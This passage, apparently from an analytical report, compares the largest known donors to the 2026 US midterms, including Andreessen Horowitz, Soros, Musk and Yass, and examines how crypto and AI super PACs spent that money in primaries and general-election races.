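Almost all of Soros's $102.9 million went to his family's super PAC, Democracy PAC. According to a New York Times article that the Miami Herald republished as *Talarico Leads a Democratic Cash Surge* (2026), one group associated with Soros gave it $52 million in 2025 and another gave $50 million in January 2026. Those two gifts make up all but about $900,000 of his total. Democracy PAC's filing for the first quarter of 2026 lists the January donor as the Fund for Policy Reform, with an address in Wilmington, Delaware.

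Democracy PAC, the Soros family's committee, holds money and gives it to other groups, which buy ads and organize voters. It reported no independent expenditures in the first half of 2026. From January through March it gave $23.8 million to other political committees, including $9 million to the main super PAC backing Senate Democrats. At the end of March it still had $72.9 million, about 71 percent of what the Soros groups had put in since the start of 2025, and had paid out roughly $29 million.

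The balance changed little before the Times published its count. Democracy PAC's next filing shows only $932,000 in political gifts in April, mostly to Americans for Family Values and to Fair Fight, a voting-rights group. The committee also paid $600,000 in federal tax that month. It resumed larger gifts in late May and early June, giving $3.5 million to the Working Families Party's PAC and $2 million to HMP, the main super PAC for House Democrats. None of these gifts would raise Soros's total, because the Times had already counted the money when it reached Democracy PAC.

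The $102.9 million is therefore a good measure of what Soros had committed to politics, but not of what Democratic groups had received from him. Counting only the money that had left Democracy PAC would reduce his total to about $30 million, the lowest of the four.

That comparison would be unfair unless the other donors faced the same test, and a lot of a16z's money was also unspent. Leading the Future had over $51 million in the bank in mid-April, according to Bloomberg Government. The firm had given up sole control of its money, though, since Leading the Future and Fairshake both have other large donors, while Democracy PAC's only contribution in the first half of 2026 came from a Soros group.

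### Musk

Musk kept giving to Republicans even while he was feuding with Trump. In May 2025, after the conservative candidate he had backed with $25 million lost a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, he wrote that he would do "a lot less" political spending. The pause lasted about two months, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He’d Stop Political Spending*. On June 27 he split $15 million evenly among three Republican super PACs: MAGA Inc., the Senate Leadership Fund and its House counterpart, the Congressional Leadership Fund. Schouten's *Elon Musk gave $15 million to Republican allies* notes that he made these gifts during his feud with Trump over a spending bill, days before he announced his own party.

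Musk later dropped the new party and kept giving to Republicans. Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk Pours Millions Into GOP 2026 Midterm Fight* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he gave the two congressional super PACs another $5 million each at the end of 2025. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to Fight for Kentucky, which supported the Republican Senate candidate Nate Morris.

Those gifts come to $35 million. Most of the other $50 million seems to have gone to America PAC, Musk's own super PAC. Lake (2026), in *Money usually wins elections*, reports an analysis of FEC data through March 1 by Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group. The group found that billionaires had given America PAC $45.3 million and that Musk had given almost $71 million in all. His $25 million to the three Republican super PACs in 2025 plus that $45.3 million makes $70.3 million, so nearly all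 of America PAC's billionaire money was probably his. The data evidently didn't include the Kentucky gift, since it appeared in filings only in April. Musk gave America PAC about $1.6 million more in March, which leaves roughly $3 million of the May figure unexplained.

Some of Musk's money may have had little to do with the midterms. Legal Insurrection quotes a Newsmax count of about $42 million in political gifts from Musk since June 2025. Subtracting the $25 million he gave three Republican super PACs leaves at most $17 million for America PAC, so he probably gave it about $28 million before June. America PAC may well have spent part of that on the Wisconsin court race that spring. The Times assigned gifts to the cycle by date, so it counted gifts from early 2025 toward the midterms even if they paid for that race.

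America PAC had not yet started spending its remaining money on the midterms either. The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms* says the committee had about $50 million in September, when it reported its first spending for the 2026 election.

Musk could also afford to increase his giving far more than anyone else on the list. Lake describes him as the world's first trillionaire, and $85 million is less than 0.01 percent of a trillion dollars. Cameron puts his total at around $445 million by mid-October.

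### Yass

Yass, who co-founded the trading firm Susquehanna International Group, spread his money more widely. The largest gifts in The Keystone's *This pro-voucher Pa. billionaire is looking to influence midterm elections* are these:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| V PAC | $20 million | electing Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican, as governor of Ohio |
| MAGA Inc. | $16 million | supporting Trump and his allies |
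| School Freedom Fund | $15 million | electing supporters of school vouchers |
| AFC Victory Fund | $4 million | electing supporters of school vouchers |
| Aurora Action Network | $675,000 | repealing election rules in Alaska |

The Revolving Door Project adds $740,100 for a fund that supports Republican Senate campaigns and $100,000 for one run by Tom Emmer, the House Republican whip. All of these gifts total about $56.5 million, which leaves about $25 million of the May figure unaccounted for. Some of that may have gone to the conservative groups Yass supported in the 2024 cycle, when he gave $19 million to Club for Growth Action, the super PAC of an anti-tax group, and $13 million to the libertarian Protect Freedom PAC.

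Yass is most closely associated with school vouchers, which let families use public money for private schools. The School Freedom Fund, an affiliate of the Club for Growth, depends on him for almost all its money. He gave it $10 million in 2025, and an FEC table shows that it raised just over $10 million that year and ended the year with $9.2 million. According to The Keystone, the committees he funds have spent millions to defeat Republican state legislators who side with public schools.

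At least a quarter of Yass's total went to committees focused on state contests. V PAC backs a candidate for governor, and Aurora Action Network supports ballot measures to end Alaska's ranked-choice voting and its disclosure rules for dark money. Both committees report to the FEC, so their donors appear in federal data alongside donors to congressional races. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to who was trying hardest to influence Congress. The rank of a donor to state races can also depend on where the committee files its reports.

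Yass also has a business interest in federal policy. Susquehanna was an early investor in ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and he gave to MAGA Inc. while the Trump administration was delaying a ban on the app and negotiating a sale that let ByteDance keep a stake. The timing doesn't establish why he gave, but it suggests that a16z wasn't the only donor among the four with money at stake. Musk's companies also depend on government contracts and approvals.

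### A party, a cause or an industry

a16z differed most clearly from the other donors in the committees it chose. Most of its money went to Fairshake and Leading the Future, which each serve one industry and support candidates from both parties. None of the other donors' known large gifts went to such a committee. Soros's money helps Democrats and left-leaning groups, and at least 95 percent of the Musk gifts described above went to committees that work for Republicans.

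A gift to a party's Senate super PAC helps whichever candidates the party most needs to elect. Strategists can move the money from Georgia to Maine as the polls change, and the donor gets a better chance of a majority that will govern roughly as he would like. A gift to Fairshake has a narrower aim and can help a Democrat in one state and a Republican in the next. It is worth making even if the donor has no idea who will control the Senate, and it gives politicians in both parties a reason to avoid offending the industry.

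Single-industry committees used to be a smaller part of American politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* sorts the super PACs before Andreessen's into partisan groups, the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and "everyone else." The a16z money is notable partly because it made a single-industry committee as rich as some partisan ones.

Yass's approach is the closest to a16z's, since he also judges candidates on one issue and pays to defeat members of the party he generally supports. But his school-choice committees work mainly within the Republican Party, and he gave the two in the table $19 million, about a fifth of the $97.5 million that a16z gave to its two industry committees.

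The party labels in the Times's later lists don't show this difference. In the August list, as republished by RecentlyHeard, Andreessen and Horowitz are labeled "Republican," as are Musk and Yass. According to Periodismo Digital, the autumn list gives donors a party label if they sent at least $10 million to committees affiliated with that party. The firm and its founders had passed that threshold by May, so the label is correct under that rule, but it is based on less than 15 percent of their money, while the "Democrat" label for Soros reflects nearly all of his.

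The ranking doesn't show which side had the most money behind it. Some of a16z's money was meant to elect Democrats, so its $12.6 million lead over Soros was not an equal advantage for Republicans.

### Is a firm with two founders one donor?

The May count compares three individuals with a company and two people. Splitting the $115.5 million equally would give Andreessen and Horowitz about $57.8 million each, less than Soros, Musk or Yass. Their personal gifts weren't equal, but those gifts came to no more than about $12 million. Even if one man had made all of them, along with half of the firm's donations, his total would be only about $64 million.

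There is a good case for grouping them anyway. Most of the money came from a business they run together, and the available filings divide its large gifts equally between them. Nobody outside the firm can tell how much of a $25 million check reflects each man's politics. They also want the same things from the donations. The Times's August list describes the founders and the firm as "aiming to shape regulations on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence," without separating one man's goals from the other's.

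Their small personal gifts look coordinated too. Follow the Crypto lists two gifts of $6,667 and one of $6,666 to the campaign of Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, on March 26 and 27, 2026, for a total of $20,000. Gifts to a fund for Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, were $4,001, $4,000 and $3,999, or $12,000 in all. People who decide separately how much to give don't usually choose amounts like these, so somebody seems to have picked a round total and divided it.

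The totals were split among three givers, the third being the partner Chris Dixon, whom the Times left out of its May count. If coordinated giving makes people one donor, Dixon belongs in the group, and perhaps other partners do too. The amounts are far too small to affect the ranking, but they show that limiting the group to "the firm and its founders" is partly a matter of convenience.

The founders have also sometimes kept their own politics separate from the company's. Chapman and Allison reported that when the founders decided to support Trump in 2024, their donations would be personal, not from the firm. That is a reason to count such gifts separately, and Andreessen's $3 million to MAGA Inc. in early 2025 fits this pattern. The distinction had weakened by March 2026, when the firm itself probably gave MAGA Inc. $6 million.

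Some commentators instead left the founders out of the description. In a video for the media outlet More Perfect Union, Morrow and Mascorro introduce the new power in political spending with the line "it isn't even a person, it's a company." This makes the firm sound like a corporation outspending individual billionaires, but two wealthy men run it, and the filings attribute its largest gifts to them.

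The choice of unit changes the leader in some cases but not in others:

| What counts as one donor | Largest total on a16z's side | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| The firm and both founders | over $115.5 million | a16z |
| The firm without the founders' personal gifts | about $104 million to $107 million | a16z, narrowly |
| Each founder, with half of the firm's gifts | about $57.8 million | Soros |
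| Each name on the filings | probably no more than $65.5 million | Musk |

The lower end of the firm-only estimate adds the $47.5 million for Fairshake, the $50 million for Leading the Future and the probable $6 million for MAGA Inc. The higher end starts from the Times article republished by the Miami Herald, which put the firm's contributions at about $77 million in mid-April. That figure must leave out the November 2024 payment to Fairshake, because the firm's gifts to the two industry super PACs would otherwise total $97.5 million. It also came too early to include the March gift to MAGA Inc. Adding both gives about $106.5 million. On either estimate, the firm alone leads Soros only if the count includes the November 2024 gift.

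Counting donations strictly by the name on each check wouldn't necessarily be fairer, as the last row of the table shows. It would split the firm's total, which came from at least two companies with different legal names, but it would also split Soros's, since his two largest gifts came from separate organizations. Musk would then rank first with $85 million, mainly because he gave in his own name.

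The Times also grouped other donors in its later lists, so its treatment of a16z looks less like a special case. The August list combines George Soros with his son Alex, and Richard Uihlein with his wife, Elizabeth, both longtime Republican donors. The Times explains that some donors share an entry because of "close familial or business relationships." Since Soros's total can include money from two organizations and, later, his son, it is reasonable for a16z's to include money from the company and its two founders. But a16z's combined total does not mean that either Andreessen or Horowitz personally gave more than Soros, Musk or Yass.

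## Do other counts agree, and what do they miss?

Published totals for a16z's midterm donations range from about $52 million to $149 million, mostly because groups use different counting rules. Some count only gifts from companies or only gifts to crypto and AI committees, and several leave out the $23.5 million that the firm gave right after the 2024 election. Adjusting for those choices brings most of the figures close to the May count. It is harder to explain why Public Citizen's figure is missing a $24 million gift and why a figure from the Americans for Tax Fairness (ATF) Action Fund has roughly $33 million extra.

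Americans for Financial Reform totals gifts to the main crypto and AI committees. Citation Needed's *Companies*, a page of White's Tech Influence Watch, covers all giving by companies in those industries. Claypool's *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026), written for Public Citizen, counts gifts from for-profit corporations in any industry. The ATF Action Fund counts spending by billionaire families, and Portside's *172 Billionaire Families Have Spent Record $1.7 Billion on 2026 Midterms* (2026) gives the results. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) has a total for AI donors. OpenSecrets ranks people by their gifts to outside groups, and Cameron lists five of the leading names.

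| Count | Donors and gifts included | Period | Result for a16z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, May | the firm and its founders, gifts to federal committees | from November 2024 | over $115.5 million |
| ATF Action Fund, in Portside | billionaire families | 2026 elections, published in October | $149 million for the two founders' families |
| Citation Needed | crypto and AI companies | 2026 cycle | about $94 million |
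| Americans for Financial Reform | the firm and its founders, gifts to major crypto and AI committees | from January 2025 | $74 million |
| Claypool | for-profit corporations, gifts of $5,000 or more to super PACs and similar committees | 2026 cycle, through March 2026 | $51.65 million |
| Campaign Legal Center | AI companies and their leaders, gifts to industry super PACs and dark-money groups | before the midterms, published in September | part of a shared total of over $180 million |
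| OpenSecrets, in Cameron | individuals, gifts to outside groups | 2025–2026 cycle, through mid-October | neither founder among the five names |

### The totals that fit

Americans for Financial Reform counted $74 million, which is the firm's $50 million to Leading the Future plus its $24 million to Fairshake in December 2025. The group deliberately left out gifts to candidates and to committees outside the AI and crypto industries. Adding those gifts brings the total to $92 million, which matches the May count if that count starts in January 2025.

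Citation Needed attributes to a16z 18 percent of the $522 million that 72 companies had given, or about $94 million. Because of rounding, the exact figure could be between $91 million and $97 million. Citation Needed tracks executives, senior employees and major investors at these companies. The a16z figure should be slightly above $92 million if it includes gifts from the firm's other partners, whom the Times left out.

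The tracker also avoids the main double-counting error. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists four gifts of $12.5 million each under the founders' names, but attributes a total of $50 million to the firm.

The $94 million probably dates from the autumn, since White put the total for all tracked companies and people at $526.6 million in October. If so, the firm had given very little since May, which fits the flat total in the Times's August list.

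All of these groups start from the same FEC filings, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the filings include everything a16z gave.

White also gives a figure of $139.9 million for a16z, from a list of money that companies and governments have directed to Trump and his family. It doesn't belong in the table, because election donations can be only a small part of that list. The list includes $2.3 billion from the United Arab Emirates, and foreign governments may not donate to US elections.

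### The gift missing from Public Citizen's count

Claypool's total of $51.65 million consists of $50 million for Leading the Future and $1.65 million for the Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC for House Republicans. That made a16z the largest corporate donor in crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting, the industries Claypool examines most closely.

Different counting rules explain much of the $64 million difference from the May count. Claypool leaves out the founders' personal gifts, any money for candidates and parties, and apparently the November 2024 payment. Claypool also leaves out the $24 million to Fairshake, even though it meets every condition, since a company gave it to a super PAC in December 2025, within the period. Claypool instead writes that the firm "has apparently shifted priorities" from crypto to AI.

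Claypool seems to have simply left out the $24 million gift. Claypool finds $82.6 million in gifts from crypto companies to Fairshake, and adding the gift would make $106.6 million, close to the $106.2 million that Americans for Financial Reform found. One possible cause, though only a guess, is that the firm's gifts are filed under two legal names, so a search for the name in Leading the Future's filings would miss the crypto money. The omission matters because it makes a16z look as if it had given up on crypto.

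Claypool's tables also weaken one piece of evidence for a16z's probable $6 million gift to MAGA Inc. Of the $6 million that Public Citizen attributes to Big Tech and AI companies, $5 million comes from Tools for Humanity, Sam Altman's eye-scanning company, and the other $1 million evidently comes from RapidX Labs. The main evidence for the a16z gift is therefore the entry that appeared on Follow the Crypto in April. The gift's absence from Claypool's tables isn't strong evidence against it, because the much larger Fairshake gift is absent too.

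In a smaller mismatch, Claypool's figure for the Congressional Leadership Fund is $1.5 million higher than the one on Follow the Crypto in April. Either the tracker hadn't yet recorded a second gift or one of the two figures is wrong.

Public Citizen later added second-quarter filings, which raised its total for all corporations from $517 million to $646 million. According to its *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the main recipients of the added money were an online betting super PAC, MAGA Inc. and Americans for Prosperity, a group associated with the Koch family. Neither Fairshake nor Leading the Future was among them.

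### The $149 million total

The ATF Action Fund found that 172 billionaire families had given more than $1.7 billion by early October. The Andreessen and Horowitz families together ranked first with $149 million, but the count was published before the filings that put Musk far ahead.

Gifts from relatives probably don't explain why this total is so much higher than the Times's, because the three gifts that Follow the Crypto lists from Felicia Horowitz, Ben Horowitz's wife, add up to $16,334. New donations probably don't explain it either, since another $33 million to federal committees should have pushed Citation Needed's autumn figure well past $94 million.

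The $149 million figure may include double counting, since the same money appears in filings under both the firm's name and the founders' names. But counting any one of the large gifts twice wouldn't produce that total. The ATF Action Fund may also have included money for state elections, which the Times left out. The difference remains unexplained. The May count is more reliable because the filings account for nearly all of it.

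The ATF ranking is still useful because it compares a16z's founders with Soros, Yass and Musk. The ATF Action Fund used its own rules and also put the founders first, which gives some independent support for the order in the May article, though the support would be stronger if the total were easier to reproduce. Claypool and Citation Needed also put a16z first, but they rank companies, so Soros and Yass could not have appeared above it.

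### Rankings of people and AI donors

Andreessen and Horowitz rank lower in a list of individuals. Cameron lists five OpenSecrets totals, the lowest of which is Michael Bloomberg's $57.9 million. Even if each founder were credited with half of the entire May count, each would have about $57.8 million, just behind Bloomberg.

Soros isn't on Cameron's list either, probably because organizations made his largest gifts, although Musk's total includes money from a trust and a company. Counts can also differ a lot on one person's total. Cameron reports that the Times put Bloomberg's pledged spending at over $80 million, at least $22 million more than OpenSecrets did.

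The Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180 million combines gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Greg Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and others. The firm's $50 million to Leading the Future would make up more than a quarter of it. Since the total includes money for groups that don't disclose their donors, it can't come from FEC filings alone. Brunet instead examines how the 40 largest midterm donors have changed since 2010. One change is a decline in transparency, which affects every count in the table.

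### Nonprofits that hide their donors

Waldman (2026), in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms*, cites a Times finding that dark money in the 2026 elections had reached $1 billion by late summer. That is almost nine times the $115.5 million the Times counted for Andreessen Horowitz in May. Waldman, who heads the Brennan Center, expects the real dark money total to be much higher. The Brennan Center counted at least $1.9 billion in dark money in federal races in 2024, nearly double the record set in 2020, though both were presidential election years.

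a16z's most obvious connection to this kind of money is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run ads about policy while the super PAC worked on elections. Its first campaign had a budget of $10 million and called for "a uniform national approach to AI," according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. An ad that argues for a law without telling people how to vote generally isn't an independent expenditure, so most of this spending never has to appear in FEC filings.

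Some of the group's publicity was also hard to recognize as advertising. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes big technology companies, summarizes a WIRED investigation into Build American AI's use of paid influencers on TikTok and Instagram. Some of those influencers had left-leaning audiences. The title goes further than the public record, because the firm's public gifts to Leading the Future don't establish who pays for Build American AI.

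The network's own announcements suggest roughly how much money the counts could be missing. By the autumn, Citation Needed had found $80.8 million in donations to the network's federal super PACs, at least $59 million less than the total Leading the Future had announced in April. The difference may have gone to nonprofits or state committees, or donors may have promised it without paying.

a16z could have supplied a lot of that money or none of it. If it had provided two-thirds, its share of the donations to Leading the Future itself, the hidden part would be about $40 million, and the firm and its founders would have given over $150 million in all. No public record shows that this happened. But the example suggests that the missing amount could be larger than any of the May article's gaps between a16z and its rivals.

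People who study campaign finance call donations that reach a super PAC through a nonprofit or a shell company "gray money." The Nation (2026) argues that gray money has undercut the disclosure system the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. The DISCLOSE Act, which would have tightened disclosure rules, passed the House in 2010 but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

Birnbaum (2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center accused two AI super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, of sending over 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. The complaint says this conceals who ultimately received the money. It doesn't cast doubt on what a16z gave, but even a fully disclosed donation can become hard to follow once a committee spends it.

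### State races, lobbying and promises

Companies can spend large sums on state elections without affecting their place in a federal ranking. Claypool notes that Meta was putting $65 million into state-level super PACs to oppose lawmakers who support AI regulation. Meta would have ranked above a16z in Claypool's table if that money had gone to federal super PACs. The May count would also miss any gift a16z made directly to a state committee. But it does include some money that went to state politics, because Leading the Future passed $3 million to its Florida committee.

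None of these counts includes lobbying costs, because companies report those to Congress every quarter, separately from the donations that committees report to the FEC. Even a precise spending figure would be a poor measure of a16z's access to officials. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that the firm is regularly the first outside call for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. They usually speak to Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington. These calls may matter more than a large donation, although the donations may be part of why officials call.

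These counts of election money also leave out donations to the president's inauguration. The Campaign Legal Center says AI companies joined a rush to give to Trump's inaugural committee after the 2024 election, when he dropped the customary limits on such gifts.

Leaving out the firm's other partners makes much less difference. Alex Rampell gave $250,000, but most of the others' gifts listed on Follow the Crypto are a few thousand dollars each. For example, Anthony Albanese, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a fund for Representative Ritchie Torres, and the investor David Ulevitch gave $3,000 to Torres's campaign.

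The companies a16z invests in are a bigger source of money. Americans for Financial Reform found that Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap had put over $81 million into Fairshake since January 2025. None of the counts in the table includes that money in a16z's total, which is correct because owning part of a company doesn't mean deciding where it donates. But the firm can still benefit from that political spending.

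Pledges are the easiest omission to defend, because a ranking that included them would credit donors for money they might never give. Fellowship PAC, a crypto super PAC, promised to spend at least $100 million, but FEC data showed only $11 million in receipts when Claypool wrote. Anthropic had announced $20 million for a group that backs AI regulation, but the filings didn't yet show the gift. *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two largest AI committees had spent at least $44 million by the end of June, while the groups themselves put their fundraising at more than $200 million.

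### What "largest known donor" can mean

a16z ranked first as of May 2026 by the Times's method, which treats the firm and its founders as one donor and counts donations from November 2024. Because some gifts are undisclosed, the $115.5 million is close to a minimum for what a16z gave, but its rank is less certain because other donors' undisclosed gifts could put them ahead. The ranking also doesn't show that a16z had the most political influence, since it doesn't measure access, such as whether a senior official calls the firm's lobbyist first.

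## What did the committees do with the money?

The Fairshake and Leading the Future networks spent roughly $190 million on the 2026 elections. They won most of the races they entered, but many of those were never close. About half of Fairshake's money backed candidates who lost, including more than $50 million in Ohio's Senate race. Leading the Future spent the most against Alex Bores, a sponsor of AI regulation in New York. He lost his primary to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

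### From donation to ad

The main super PAC passed most of the money to a party affiliate, which spent it on independent expenditures such as TV ads and mailers. By September 2026, Fairshake's Democratic affiliate had received $28 million from other committees and only $350,000 directly from donors, according to White in *Protect Progress*. The affiliate had spent $24 million on races.

Fairshake also bought $13.2 million of ads itself by late July, by Duong's count for Americans for Financial Reform, while Leading the Future left all such spending to its affiliates. Leading the Future's network often routed money through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice the Campaign Legal Center complained about to the FEC. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, puts the amount routed this way at more than $30 million.

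| | Fairshake and affiliates | Leading the Future and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $193 million in January 2026 | $80.8 million in donations by autumn 2026 |
| Transferred to affiliates | $50 million from January to May 2026 | $20 million by the end of March 2026 |
| Spent on races by July 28, 2026 | $67.7 million | $25.7 million |
| Spent on races by the election | $154.5 million | about $35 million |
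| Left afterwards | perhaps $40 million | just over $20 million |

Two of these figures are estimates. Reuters' *The New Kingmakers* (2026) reported in August that Fairshake had about $130 million left. Fairshake spent roughly $87 million on races after late July, which would leave a little over $40 million if no large gifts arrived in the autumn. The Leading the Future estimate adds the $25.7 million the committee had spent by July to about $10 million for the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED for the $10 million figure.

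*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses Transformer's tracker and reports a lower count, $27.9 million in spending by all the pro-industry AI super PACs through November 6. That is hard to reconcile with the July figure, unless the tracker leaves out some spending. The higher estimate fits better with the $30 million that went through Delaware companies.

On the higher estimate, about $25 million of the donations to Leading the Future's network was neither spent on reported election ads nor still in the bank. That includes the $3 million for Florida's state races. The rest may have gone to staff, polling and transfers to other groups.

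Each super PAC pools its donors' money, so nobody can trace a16z's dollars to a particular race. The best available substitute is to divide the spending on each race in proportion to what each donor gave. The firm supplied about a quarter of the money Fairshake's network had in January and about 60 percent of the donations to Leading the Future's network. By that measure, it accounted for about $5 million of the campaign against Bores and around $14 million of the spending on the Ohio race. These figures are only averages. As far as the filings show, the firm didn't choose to spend those sums there, and another donor's money could just as well have paid for the ads.

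### What the ads were about

Duong found that most of the crypto committees' ads had nothing to do with crypto, and that the main AI committees also preferred other subjects. In Illinois, Think Big, the Democratic affiliate of Leading the Future, promoted the House candidates Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean by citing their votes for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law.

Its Republican counterpart, American Mission, took the same approach in Texas. It spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior," according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad's closest reference to AI was a mention of his support for investing in technology to "defeat China." Gober won the nomination.

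This makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly politician. Few Republican primary voters in Texas choose a candidate for his views on federal preemption, but many care whether he supports Trump, so a win for one of these candidates is weak evidence that voters agree with the industry.

### The Manhattan primary

The most expensive fight over AI was in New York's 12th District, a heavily Democratic seat in Manhattan where the June 23 primary effectively decided the election. Bores, a state Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. Leading the Future, which wanted one national standard instead of such state laws, made him its main target.

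Think Big spent just over $8 million against Bores. Its ads tied him to work that the data company Palantir had done for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The subject was damaging in a Democratic primary but awkward for this network, because Joe Lonsdale, whose company had helped fund American Mission, co-founded Palantir.

Bores had even richer supporters. Public First, a rival network that favors stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC funded by Chris Larsen also supported him. Larsen co-founded Ripple, which had joined a16z in funding Fairshake, so two of the crypto industry's allies were funding opposite sides of a dispute over AI.

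Published totals for the AI money vary with the groups they include. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million from the two main networks. Sataua's figures add up to about $23 million, and Fortune (2026) reports $27 million, including $19 million from all the pro-safety AI super PACs. Outside groups of every kind spent more than $40 million, which made this the cycle's most expensive House primary.

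Nearly all of the AI money was spent for or against Bores, although Reuters describes it as spending on two competing Democrats. Micah Lasher, who had no large AI backer, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you."

Many reports simplified the race to a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic and gave less attention to a16z, Leading the Future's largest donor. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept some distance from the ads. OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it, although its president was one of Leading the Future's main donors. Anthropic gave to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that its money not go to elections.

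It isn't clear that the attack ads caused Bores to lose. His supporters had about twice as much money as Leading the Future, and voters had other candidates and issues to consider. The ads could have cost him votes that his supporters' money didn't win back, or the whole fight could have put people off. Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who took that silence as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused his loss.

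Even if the ads worked, they achieved only part of what Leading the Future would have wanted. They would have kept a sponsor of state regulation out of Congress, and the $8 million may have worried other legislators considering similar bills. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

### Other primaries

Fairshake's most expensive primary defeat was in Illinois in March, where its network spent about $10.4 million trying to stop Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton from becoming the Democratic nominee for an open Senate seat. Her opponents, Robin Kelly and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had each voted for at least one crypto-friendly bill in the House. Stratton won the primary and then the seat in November. The network also failed to defeat La Shawn Ford in another Illinois race and Oliver Gilbert in Florida.

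The committees had more success in other races. In a Democratic contest in Houston, crypto committees spent $6.4 million to support Christian Menefee and oppose Al Green, a skeptic of the industry. Menefee won, although Duong notes that many observers had expected that from the start. In the Republican Senate primaries, Barry Moore won in Alabama with $13.7 million in support from crypto and AI money, and Andy Barr won in Kentucky with nearly $8 million from crypto groups. Moore and Barr also won their general elections in November.

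The two networks that a16z funded sometimes backed the same candidate. Protect Progress and Think Big both spent money to defend Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who had also received donations from the firm's partners. Together with another crypto committee, they spent $2.8 million on his primary, which he won.

Committees could also stay out of a race for tactical reasons. Fairshake had looked ready to support Representative Dan Goldman, another New York Democrat, who had voted for the CLARITY Act and was facing the crypto critic Brad Lander. It spent nothing, and Goldman lost. A committee's win rate does not include losses by allies it decided not to support.

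*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that all crypto super PACs combined spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, or 64 percent, backed winners. These races were the best part of the industry's year.

### Leading the Future pulls back

In July, Leading the Future seemed to be saving money for a big autumn campaign. It had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by late June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it had $31 million available.

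By October 26, the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its latest filings showed $34 million in the bank. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct election spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on races for safe seats.

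Public hostility to AI is the most common explanation. Opposition to data centers and worry about jobs had grown quickly over the year, and candidates were competing to look tougher on the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." An ad that doesn't mention AI is less useful once journalists and opponents tell voters who paid for it.

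Leading the Future may also have been cautious because it wanted allies in both parties, which heavy spending in races that will decide control of Congress could put at risk. But Fairshake had the same reason to hold back, and it spent more after July than in the whole of the cycle before then. The difference suggests that AI's unpopularity mattered. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

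Spending on safe seats still had some value. Sledge suggested that the aim might be to gain "a few friends in Congress," because a handful of members can be enough to block a bill. A small ad campaign for a candidate certain to win also attracts little attention. By October, though, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### The general election

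Fairshake lost its big autumn campaign in Ohio. Crypto committees spent more than $40 million to support Senator Jon Husted, a Republican, and $24 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier. Brown won, although the total was more than the industry had ever spent on one race.

Fairshake did not spend all of the $64 million in Ohio. White puts its total spending on the three competitive general election races it lost at $58.6 million, so other crypto groups probably paid for some of the Ohio campaign. The other two losing candidates were House Republicans Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the subcommittee on digital assets.

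Fairshake's one competitive win was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent. Osborn had spoken well of crypto, but Fairshake was protecting a proven ally, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, who sat on the Banking Committee and had voted for the CLARITY Act.

The largest AI bet on a competitive general election also failed. American Mission and Building the Future, a related super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, including her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

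The table lists the main contests, including the primaries. Some amounts include other committees in the same industry.

| Race | Industry money and side taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
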